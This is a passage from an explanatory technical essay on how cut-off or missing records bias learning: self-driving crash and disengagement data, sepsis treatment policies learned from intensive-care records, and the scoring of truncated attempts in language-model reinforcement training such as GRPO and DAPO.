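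These comparisons also have a missing-data problem, because people don't report all their crashes. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead adjusted the self-driving data. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

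The judgements were subjective, but the IIHS method didn't require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report, and both methods showed a large reduction. The injury figures make the cars look slightly safer than they are, because about half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

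This record gives mixed evidence about the 2020 simulation. Angled collisions made up 23 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS analysis, which fits the simulation's finding that supervised driving had hidden many such collisions. But in Waymo's longer record, only 15 of roughly 180 injury crashes were between vehicles at an intersection, and 88 were rear-end collisions. The two studies classify crashes differently, and the IIHS left out minor ones. Waymo had also used the 2019 takeovers to improve its software, so some of the collisions in the simulation may no longer happen.

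The safety record of driverless cars doesn't show how safe they would be in places where companies still keep an operator at the wheel. Companies remove the operator where they think the car is ready, so the remaining supervised miles may well be harder. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

### California's disengagement counts

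For years, the best-known public figures on self-driving tests were California's counts of *disengagements*. From 2014, companies had to report each year how often their test cars' automation switched off because of a technical failure or because the driver had to take over for safety. In February 2026, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the figures for another 9 million test miles, adding that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars that already had a permit for commercial service.

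The counts measure how often a company's drivers intervened under that definition, and the accompanying descriptions can help identify recurring faults, but neither shows how many interventions prevented a crash. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, drew attention to the developer Nuro, whose cars went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The cars may have got worse, or Nuro may have tested on harder roads or told its drivers to step in sooner. If 5% of the disengagements prevented a crash in 2024 and 1% did in 2025, prevented crashes would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.5 per 100,000 miles while the disengagement rate tripled.

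Because companies want to keep the number of takeovers low, drivers may wait longer before they intervene, which would reduce the number but make testing more dangerous.

Crash records can mislead when the automation shuts off just before impact. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. A log that kept only the first event would contain a disengagement but no automated crash. To capture such cases, federal rules require a report if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Teoh and colleagues likewise counted a crash as automated if the supervisor had taken over only in a last-moment attempt to avoid it.

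California stopped requiring disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV agreed with commenters that the reports risked collecting too many routine events with no bearing on safety. Companies now report mileage, crashes, and takeovers made in response to a system failure. A system failure means a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably, so the new count may miss a takeover from a car that worked as designed but was about to make a bad decision.

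The new reports also include hard braking by test cars, if the car slows sharply by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. This is useful because braking doesn't end the automated drive, so the record shows what followed. But an operator who takes over early prevents the hard braking too.

Companies must also report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Stranding is another competing risk, because a stranded car can't go on to crash. Unlike a safety-driver takeover, it is part of how the driverless service operates. The crash rate is still a correct measure of how often these cars crash, but it leaves out the trouble they cause by blocking roads.

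### Adding crashes to the training data

Driving models learn mostly from logs with very few collisions. Since 2025, several research groups have added dangerous scenes to the training data of *planners*, the models that choose a car's path.

The lack of crashes in training data is only one reason that planners collide. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that a planner trained by imitation closely matched expert paths but still often collided or left the road. It attributes this partly to the planner averaging different demonstrations. If some drivers pass a parked van on the left and others on the right, a path halfway between them hits the van, even though every demonstration was safe.

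*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides the clearest comparison. It gave two existing planners different kinds of extra data. The table shows how often each planner then collided in NeuroNCAP, a simulated test of dangerous situations.

| Extra training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery data | 23.8% | 34.7% |
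| Dangerous scenes built by fixed rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Dangerous scenes with the original driver's path as the correct answer | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The last method cut collisions by more than half for one planner and by almost half for the other, and largely preserved normal driving. On a separate test, however, DiffusionDrive scored better with each of the other three kinds of extra data than with this one.

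The scenes in the fourth row add a threat to a recorded drive but keep the path of the original driver, who never faced it. They therefore train the planner to carry on as if the threat weren't there. DiffusionDrive gained nothing from this training, although SparseDrive still improved. The scenes also weren't aimed at a particular planner, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the unchanged path.

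Adding a danger to a log therefore requires adding a sensible response to it. *SimScale* (2025) tried two ways of generating responses for simulated situations that no human driver had faced. One steers the car back to where the human driver ended up. The other uses a separate planner to choose the response, and it generally worked better. Planners that choose by scoring candidate paths gained most when they received only the simulator's scores for those situations, without demonstrations.

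*OnCue* (2026) supplied demonstrations of successful collision avoidance in tests where other road users are hidden from view. It trained one version of a planner called LatentDriver on ordinary logs and another on equal parts logs and demonstrations. On 484 new tests, the second version's collision rate was 54.8 percentage points lower than the first's, and it responded safely in 37.8% of tests, compared with 6.5% for the first.

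A planner could achieve some of this by driving slowly, and the second version did make less progress. But in the roughly 115 tests where it travelled at least as far as the first version when the hidden road user was absent, its collision rate was still 35.1 points lower. The planner evidently learned something about avoidance from the demonstrations as well as becoming slower, but it also touched other vehicles more often than the version trained on logs alone.

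Other studies let the planner crash in simulation or turn recorded drives into collisions. In *CausalDrive* (2026), a planner that practised in a learned simulator scored best of the compared models at keeping a safe time gap to possible collisions. It differed from some of those models in other ways, so its experience of crashes may not explain the whole advantage. In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) altered recorded drives to produce five types of collision and found that further training on these made planners more robust.

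Invented crashes may not resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that methods that mainly try to cause a collision can make the other drivers unrealistically aggressive. A planner trained on such drivers might become too cautious around ordinary ones. The paper instead uses reconstructions of real crashes to build more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes. It tests five planners on these scenes but doesn't train them on the scenes, so it doesn't show whether training on more realistic crashes works better.

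These results all concern behaviour, and a planner can learn to avoid collisions without inferring how much people mind them. *ReCogDrive*, for example, rewards its planner using a simulator's score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving comfortably. The engineers had already decided that collisions were bad, and the planner learned through practice which paths lead to them.

A learner could infer from takeovers how bad people think a collision is only if it knew the risk at which operators step in, as with the halted courier robot. A simulation like Waymo's can estimate that risk, but the learner would also need to know why each takeover happened. In Waymo's simulation, fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers would have ended in contact if the operator had not stepped in. If a learner treated them all as responses to danger, it would infer that operators found even a 0.1% risk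 of a minor bump unacceptable.

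## Sepsis treatment learned from intensive-care records

Intensive-care records often stop because the patient is well enough to leave, whereas safety drivers take over when they think something might go wrong. The records also stop when patients die, so a learner that compares treatments using them loses some of the best outcomes and some of the worst.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a drip. If these don't raise blood pressure enough, patients also need drugs called *vasopressors* to raise it. These patients are in septic shock, and over 40% of them die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, so researchers have tried to learn the best doses from past cases.

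### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. PhysioNet, which hosts the database, lists its sources as intensive-care systems, hospital records and the US Social Security death file. Researchers can use the death file to find out whether a patient died after leaving hospital, when the detailed record had already ended.

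The system divides each case into four-hour steps, starting up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and ending up to 48 hours after it. Its main parts are:

- **States:** 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, sorted into 750 clusters of similar patients.
- **Actions:** five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 options.
- **Reward:** +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

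The program counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

The researchers could not try this policy on patients, so they used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. They evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units, with survival in hospital as the outcome. The policy scored 84.5 and the doctors scored 56.9.

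The policy's score is implausibly high. Rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. If records last about 14 steps, as they do in MIMIC-III, the +100 reward for survival is worth about 88 at the start. The policy's average of 84.5 would then mean that fewer than 2% of patients die. The same conversion gives a death rate of about 18% under the doctors, close to the actual 16%. Better doses of fluids and vasopressors might save some of the patients who died, but are unlikely to save nearly all of them.

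Such a score could arise from the evaluation method. *Weighted importance sampling* gives each patient a weight that depends on how well the doctors' actions matched the new policy. For the evaluation, the researchers had the policy choose its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the 24 others. If doctors were equally likely to choose the preferred action and one of the others, a patient who received the other action would get about 1/2,400 as much weight at that step as a patient who received the preferred one. The estimate therefore depends mainly on patients whose doctors nearly always agreed with the policy, and those patients may have been easier to treat.

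Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy of never giving either treatment often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method evaluates such a policy only on patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that this problem doesn't affect their own policy, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. That shows the policy isn't simply copying the treatment of healthy patients. But the doctors may still have agreed with it most often on patients who had better prospects for reasons missing from the 48 variables.

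They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse, and defended 90-day survival as the reward because treatments that improve blood pressure can reduce long-term survival. They also said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### When the recording stops before the patient leaves

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found a problem with how it handles long stays. The code keeps at most 20 steps, or 80 hours, of each stay. If a patient is still in intensive care at that point, it attaches the 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there. The states don't include how long the patient has been in intensive care, so the model can't learn that these endings happen only at step 20 and spreads them over the earlier steps instead.

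Suppose every patient stays longer than 20 steps and is always in the same state. Each record has 20 steps and one ending, so the model estimates a 5% chance that a stay ends at each step. When it simulates new patients, 62% leave before step 20. The average simulated stay is still 20 steps because a few patients stay much longer.

Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model by comparing the average length of stay, which was 14.5 steps in simulation and 14.4 in the data. As the example shows, a model can pass that check and still get the timing of most endings wrong. Ji and colleagues compared the full distributions and found far too many short stays in the simulations.

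One of their cases was a man who had died within 90 days. He had advanced lung cancer, which no dose of fluids or vasopressors would have treated. The model predicted that he would survive in all five of its simulations, and in two of them his stay ended after the first four hours.

They also found that some recommendations depended on very few patients. In one patient state, 161 patients received the usual treatment, a very small amount of fluid, and 13 of them died. Six received the large doses that the model recommended, and all six survived. If the large doses had carried the same 8% risk of death, all six would still have survived about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician required only five cases to consider a treatment, whereas a pessimistic offline reinforcement learning method would have given these six cases less weight.

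### Death, discharge and withdrawal of treatment

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on the final outcome. Other studies score the patient's condition at every step, and those scores are missing after the patient leaves or dies.

Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded condition and receive the same treatment. Four hours later, 30 are recovering and would score 10 on a health scale, 60 are stable and would score 5, and 10 are failing and would score 0. The table shows the average an analyst would calculate from the recorded scores.

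| What happens before the next score | Scores recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 100 | 6.0 |
| 24 recovering patients are well enough to go | 76 | 4.7 |
| The 10 failing patients die | 90 | 6.7 |
| Both | 66 | 5.5 |

A treatment looks worse than it is when scores are missing because patients were discharged, and better than it is when they are missing because patients died. When both happen, the errors partly cancel, so a plausible average doesn't mean that the missing scores are harmless. Comparisons between treatments are also less reliable, because a treatment that gets people out of intensive care sooner loses more of its best scores.

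Withdrawal of treatment causes a different error. Doctors and families sometimes decide to stop prolonging a patient's life and concentrate on comfort. The doctors then stop the vasopressors and the patient dies. If the data don't include that decision, the learner may assign an extremely high risk to stopping vasopressors.

The developers of the AI Clinician tried to prevent this by excluding patients with "evidence of withdrawal of treatment", the phrase used in the study's Nature Research *Life Sciences Reporting Summary*. In practice, they excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer on them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours.

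Because the rule depends on the outcome, it can also hide mistakes. Suppose doctors take 100 patients off vasopressors shortly before data collection ends, and 20 die within a day. Twelve of these deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment, and eight happen because the doctors stopped the drug too early. The rule removes all 20 patients, so stopping the drug looks safe in the 80 records that remain.

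The rule also misses later withdrawals of treatment. The man with lung cancer moved to comfort care 12 days after his record ended, so he stayed in the data and his death counted against the earlier treatment. If someone used these records to infer what doctors value, the rule would also remove many of the cases in which doctors put comfort ahead of survival.

### Weighting the scores that remain

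*Inverse probability weighting* can correct for early discharge if the analyst knows how likely each score was to enter the record. In the example, 6 of the 30 recovering patients stayed, so each of their scores had a probability of 0.2 of being recorded and should count five times. If nobody died, the weighted average is

(5 × 6 × 10 + 60 × 5 + 10 × 0) / (5 × 6 + 60 + 10) = 6,

which is the true average.

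Let p be the probability that a patient's score Y is recorded, where p may depend on Y. The patient contributes Y/p to the total if the score is recorded and nothing otherwise. The expected contribution is therefore p × Y/p = Y, the same as if every score were recorded.

This works only if p is above zero. If all 10 failing patients die before the next measurement, there is no score of 0 to weight, and the correct weights for the recovering patients give an average of 6.7 instead of 6. Wald's method had the same limit. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a score with a 1% chance of being recorded counts 100 times if it appears, so the estimate can change a lot depending on whether it does.

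*Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) applied such weights to treatments meant to prolong life. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action, and their version works backwards from the last decision. The reward is survival time, so a record is complete if the patient dies during the study and incomplete if the patient drops out or is still alive when it ends. If half of all patients would still be under observation at 12 months, a patient who dies at 12 months counts twice.

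Goldberg and Kosorok also had to handle patients with different numbers of treatment decisions. People with advanced lung cancer, for example, receive one to three courses of treatment, depending on how the disease progresses, so there is no common last decision to start from. They showed how to convert this into an equivalent problem with a fixed number of decisions. The method can only maximise survival within the study period, because nobody has observed what happens later.

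Their weights assume that dropping out is unrelated to the patient's characteristics or survival time. That assumption is reasonable if people drop out because the study ends on a fixed date, much as the loading-bay recordings stopped after 3 minutes, but it is wrong for intensive care, where patients leave because they are getting better.

### When ignoring dropout is safe

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of dropout in off-policy evaluation. In their model, a patient's chance of dropping out after a treatment can depend on the patient's current state, the treatment, and the next state and reward. The next state and reward go unrecorded if the patient drops out.

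Like the offline learners described earlier, they estimate the value of a treatment from the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The simplest approach uses only steps with recorded results. They prove that this unweighted estimate converges to the right answer if dropout is random given the recorded history, but it can be wrong if dropout is informative.

Unweighted estimates survive random dropout because they compare like with like. Among patients with the same recorded condition and treatment, random dropout removes good and bad results in equal proportions, so the remaining results are a fair sample. It doesn't matter if patients in one state drop out far more often than those in another, since the method estimates a value for each state. (A plain average over all the recorded scores would not have this protection.)

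Informative dropout removes more good results than bad ones, even among patients in the same recorded state. The estimated value of that state is then too low, as are the values of all the earlier states that lead to it. To correct this, Wang and colleagues weight each recorded step by 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the probability that the patient drops out at that step. They prove that the weighted estimate converges to the right value if the model for λ is correct and no step is certain to be missing.

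### Finding the weights with a shadow variable

λ is hard to estimate because it depends on results nobody recorded. Wang and colleagues estimate it using a *shadow variable*, a recorded quantity that helps predict the result but has no further effect on whether the result goes missing. For sepsis, they use the patient's score from the previous step on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. This earlier score helps predict the patient's current condition, which is presumably what doctors base a discharge on.

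Suppose 200 patients receive the same treatment and look alike except for their coma score at the previous step, which was high for half of them and low for the other half. By the next step, some are well and the others are still ill, but only those who stay in intensive care appear in the record.

| Previous coma score | Patients at the start | Recorded as well | Recorded as ill |
|---|---|---|---|
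| High | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 100 | 8 | 48 |

Let each patient recorded as well stand for x patients and each patient recorded as ill stand for y. Each row must add up to the 100 patients who started:

16x + 16y = 100
8x + 48y = 100

The solution is x = 5 and y = 1.25, so well patients had a 20% chance of staying in the record and ill patients had an 80% chance. Well patients make up 27% of the recorded data but 60% of the weighted data.

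Without the earlier coma score, there would be only one equation, 24x + 64y = 200, which has many solutions. There would also be many solutions if the coma score didn't help predict who got well, because the two rows would then have the same proportions.

If the coma score also affected discharge directly, x and y would differ between the rows and the equations would give the wrong answer. That could easily happen if doctors wait for two good readings before discharging a patient. Suppose that, as a result, 25% of well patients with a low earlier score stay in the record instead of 20%. The analyst would record 10 of them instead of 8, and the equations would give 68% as the share of well patients instead of 60%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shadow variables are hard to find and recommend checking how the results change with a different one.

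### Tests of the weighted estimates

In their simulations, patients with better results are more likely to drop out. The table shows the results with 1,000 trajectories of up to ten steps, averaged over 250 repetitions.

| Dropout | Estimate | Average error | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unweighted | −0.04 | 96.8% |
| Random | Unweighted | −0.03 | 94.4% |
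| Informative | Unweighted | −0.61 | 82.0% |
| Informative | Weighted | −0.02 | 94.0% |

With 500 trajectories, the unweighted intervals contained the true value 90.4% of the time. Doubling the data reduced this to 82.0%, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. The weighted estimate in the table was given the correct form of the dropout model, but a more flexible version without this information was almost as good. Both used a valid shadow variable, which researchers can't guarantee in a real study.

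The researchers next applied artificial dropout to 4,490 complete sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Under their rule, a patient with normal heart and breathing rates and a modest need for oxygen had a 9% chance of dropping out at each step, or 31% if the next coma score was high. They evaluated the doctors' policy and three policies learned by standard algorithms.

| Policy | Complete records | After dropout, unweighted | After dropout, weighted |
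|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DQN | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling DQN | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| BCQ | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Weighting removed most of the error for every policy. But the unweighted estimates were all too low by similar amounts, between 0.57 and 0.72, so they ranked the four policies in the same order as the complete records did, and weighting was not needed to pick the best one. The weighted estimates were still very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the doctors' policy from about 0 to 2.

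In the full data, about 72% of patients had incomplete records, yet weighting barely changed the estimates. The estimate for the doctors rose from 2.36 to 2.38, and the other three rose by about 0.1, with standard errors between 0.33 and 0.61. Perhaps the recorded variables explain most discharges, so that dropout is close to random. Alternatively, the dropout model or the shadow variable may be wrong, so that the weights fail to correct most of the bias. The data can't show which explanation is right.

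These values provide little information about treatment. Wang and colleagues describe their choice of states, rewards and dropout model as a demonstration based on limited medical research. When lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, is steady, the printed reward formula oddly gives more to a patient whose organ-failure score has worsened by a point (7.5) than to one whose score is unchanged (5).

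The real-data analysis also covers only early discharge. Wang and colleagues introduce the problem using deaths, and point out that patients who died had worse organ-failure scores. They then set deaths aside because few patients died within 48 hours of the onset of sepsis. That number may be low partly because they selected patients by the AI Clinician's criteria, which had already removed some early deaths.

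### Scores that do not exist

Deaths are a deeper problem than missing measurements because a patient who has died has no health score to recover. Statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. Patients who leave intensive care alive still have a heart rate and a level of consciousness, even if nobody records them. Weighting the survivors to stand in for the dead would give an average that includes the health of people who aren't alive.

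Leaving out the dead doesn't solve the problem. Consider a drug that affects 100 patients as follows.

| Type of patient | Number | Score with the drug | Score without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 70 | 8 | 7 |
| Survives only with the drug | 20 | 3 | Dies |
| Dies either way | 10 | Dies | Dies |

The 90 patients who survive with the drug score 6.9 on average, while the 70 who survive without it score 7. Because the people the drug saves are in poor health, it seems to make patients slightly less healthy, although it saves 20 lives and harms nobody.

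One solution is to define the effect on health only for patients who would survive under either treatment. These patients would have a health score either way, and the drug raises that score by 1 point. The lives the drug saves are then a separate result.

This effect is hard to estimate because nobody can see which patients belong to the group. A survivor who took the drug might have died without it. If the drug never kills anyone, the analyst can infer from survival rates that 70 of the 90 survivors who took it would have survived anyway, but not which 70. They could be the healthiest 70, who average 8, or the least healthy 70, who average about 6.6. The effect on their health therefore lies between −0.4 and +1.

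The definition also becomes less useful when doctors make a new decision every four hours. An analyst comparing two policies would have to consider the patients who would survive under both, and adding a third policy would change that group. Doctors couldn't tell whether a patient belonged to it.

For choosing a treatment, an outcome that exists for every patient is more practical. The AI Clinician used survival after 90 days, and Goldberg and Kosorok used survival time. Another option is to give death a score. In the example, the drug has the higher average as long as death scores below 6.5, so any sensible score for death would favour it. When treatments trade survival against quality of life, the better treatment can depend on death's score, which can't be determined from medical records alone.

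Wang and colleagues object to penalties for dropout because the size of the penalty can strongly affect the result, and because a penalty doesn't estimate what would have happened without the dropout. This is a good objection to penalising discharge but a weaker one to penalising death, where stating how bad death is may be more honest than estimating a score that doesn't exist.

### Missing rewards in otherwise complete records

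Sometimes a patient stays under observation but a result is missing, for example because the patient feels too ill to fill in a questionnaire. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) develops a method for this case that needs no weights. The method uses the patient's next state as the shadow variable, assuming that whether a reward is missing can depend on its value but not on what happens afterwards.

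Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient feels better and 0 if not. In the records that include the reward, 80% of patients who felt better had normal blood pressure at the next step, compared with 40% of the others. The method looks for two numbers, g for normal blood pressure and b for abnormal, that give the right reward on average:

0.8g + 0.2b = 1
0.4g + 0.6b = 0

The solution is g = 1.5 and b = −1. Neither is a possible reward, but the errors average out when the analyst uses these numbers to fill in the missing rewards. Wei and colleagues call the rule that assigns them a *bridge function*. It becomes unreliable if the next state is only weakly related to the reward. If the percentages were 52% and 48%, g would be 13 and b would be −12, and small errors in the percentages would change both greatly.

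They tested the method on MIMIC-III by hiding between 20% and 80% of the rewards, with higher or lower rewards more likely to be hidden. At every level, it had a smaller error than the other methods, including an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' weighting method. But the test was unusually easy. The reward was the fall in the patient's organ-failure score from one step to the next, and the recorded states included that score, so subtracting consecutive scores would have recovered every hidden reward.

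The method also can't fill the gap left when a patient is discharged or dies, because it needs the next state. For the sepsis test, the researchers excluded patients with fewer than ten recorded steps, leaving 13,943. They also object that methods that treat a cut-off trajectory as a constraint or penalty, including one designed for truncation by death, may move the estimate away from the reward patients would have had without the cut-off. Like Wang and colleagues' similar objection, this assumes that such a reward exists.

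### Sepsis advice in 2026

Researchers are still developing such systems, and some now test how doctors use the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database estimated that the model's policy had a value 2.97 higher than the doctors'.

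In the cases where doctors are most likely to want advice, the model compared less favorably with them than it did on average. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, the model's estimated value was 1.43 lower than the doctors'. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop in the model's advantage compared with other patients was statistically significant. The same was true of patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems.

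The researchers then gave 228 critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single recommendation, even though the recommended treatment was optimal only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a similar treatment that the experts had rated higher.

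The improvement over doctors without advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077). But the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% shows that a policy's value on its own can differ greatly from its value as advice, because doctors don't always follow it. The panel's ratings don't depend on when a past patient's record stopped. They therefore provide a check that the retrospective estimates lack, although agreement among five experts can't show which patients would have lived.

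## Language-model training runs cut off before they finish

Engineers who train language models cut off long attempts at a set limit, much as the AI Clinician's code cut off records of long hospital stays. But the model stops at the limit, so there is no later outcome to attach to the unfinished attempt. The engineers have to decide how to score unfinished attempts, and their choice also changes what the model learns from the finished ones.

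### Learning from groups of attempts

*Reasoning models* write out long chains of working before they answer, and *agents* act through tools such as a command line or a search engine. Engineers train both by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. A common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO):

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
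2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a coding task, it runs the project's tests.
3. Each attempt gets *credit* equal to its score minus the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides this by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. The algorithm makes the words and actions in attempts with positive credit more likely, and those in attempts with negative credit less likely.

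These records come from the model itself and engineers choose the scoring rule, so nobody has to infer a reward. But the comparison in the third step still depends on which attempts are in the group.

Long attempts are expensive, so engineers limit each attempt's tokens (word fragments), steps or minutes. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows its coding agents 65,536 tokens and 60 turns in training to keep costs down, but twice as many tokens and 150 turns in tests. In *KLong* (2026), a full task can take more than 12 hours, so training starts with a short time limit and lengthens it in stages.

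An attempt that hits the limit may be already correct, close to a right answer, or stuck. Engineers can score it as a failure, leave it out of the update, or estimate what would have followed.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three are right, three are wrong and two hit the limit. The table shows the credit each attempt gets before any division by the standard deviation.

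| Treatment of the two cut-off attempts | Group average | Credit if right | Credit if wrong | Credit if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Leave them out entirely | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | None |
| Assume both would have succeeded | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| Count them as failures in the average, but don't train on them | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | None |

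The six finished attempts are the same in every row, yet a right answer earns anything from 0.375 to 0.625.

Leaving the two attempts out gives the same average as assuming that they would have succeeded half the time, like the six that finished. This assumption is reasonable only if hitting the limit is unrelated to how well an attempt is going. It is usually too optimistic, because hard problems take longer. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent runs from four datasets, in which the success rate fell steadily as the number of turns rose.

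The treatment also affects whether the model learns to finish. In the first row, the credits of the six finished attempts add up to +0.75, so on balance training makes finishing more likely. They add up to zero in the second row, and to −0.75 in the third, where the unfinished attempts count as better than the average finished one.

### Time limits and real endings

The third treatment goes back to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), which argues that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. A student who runs out of time in a three-hour exam loses marks because the limit is part of the exam, but a student practising at home who stops for dinner has not failed the question.

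If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to do as well as possible in 300 steps. Given this input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would be a bad way to keep hopping but is the best way to finish if nothing comes afterwards.

If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should estimate what would have come next. It learns the long-run value of a state by moving its estimate towards a target y:

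- y = r at a real ending, such as a fall
- y = r + γv̂(s′) at every other step, including the last one before a time limit

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and v̂ is the current estimate of its value. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step forever and γ = 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If the algorithm treats a time limit as a real ending, the last step gets a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The same posture in the middle of an episode still gets a target of about 100, so the learned value ends up as an average that is wrong for both. With the corrected target, a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Current software such as the *rl-triton* (2026) library also distinguishes time limits from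 real endings.

This is harder with language models. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable predictions, and GRPO makes none because it compares the scores of finished responses. In Hopper, the agent also gets a reward at each step, which keeps its predictions tied to what actually happens, while a language model often gets a single score at the end.

Suppose an agent keeps rereading the same file. It earns nothing and its situation hardly changes, so the formula becomes v̂(s) = γv̂(s). If γ is below 1, the only solution is zero. But language-model training often uses γ = 1, and then every value is a solution. If the estimate starts at 0.6, nothing in the loop will correct it, and rereading the file forever gets the same value as a 60% chance of success.

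The distinction still helps in choosing between the other two treatments. When training cuts an agent off at 60 turns on a task that takes it 80, the agent has failed if its users will also impose the 60-turn limit, but not if they will allow it 150.

### Filtering and penalties in DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. A right answer scored 1 and anything else −1. By default, attempts that hit the length limit were penalized. The researchers argued that this could punish sound reasoning purely for its length and confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. When they left these attempts out of the update, which they call *overlong filtering*, training became much more stable.

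They then added a penalty that grows with length. For an answer of L tokens, it is:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 beyond 20,480, where generation stops

A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that ends exactly at the limit scores 0. This penalizes slow reasoning, but a right answer always scores more than a wrong one. Because the penalty starts before the limit, the model can also learn to shorten its answers from attempts that finished and whose correctness is known.

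The researchers added their changes one at a time and tested each version on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging scores over 32 tries.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leave out attempts that hit the limit | 36 |
| + let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

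The two changes that deal with length account for 9 of the 20 points. This split is approximate because each gain depends on the changes already in place, and no version had the length penalty without the filter.

The benefit of filtering also seems to depend on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with increasing limits. Filtering helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 the model did better without it, especially on coding, and wrote shorter answers. A likely explanation is that a tight limit cuts off many sound attempts, while most attempts that reach a generous limit were not making progress.

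### Coding agents that do not submit

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended filtering to agents. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair real software without demonstrations, using about 4,500 tasks with eight attempts each. It left out every run that filled its context, reached the maximum number of steps or took longer than 20 minutes to generate.

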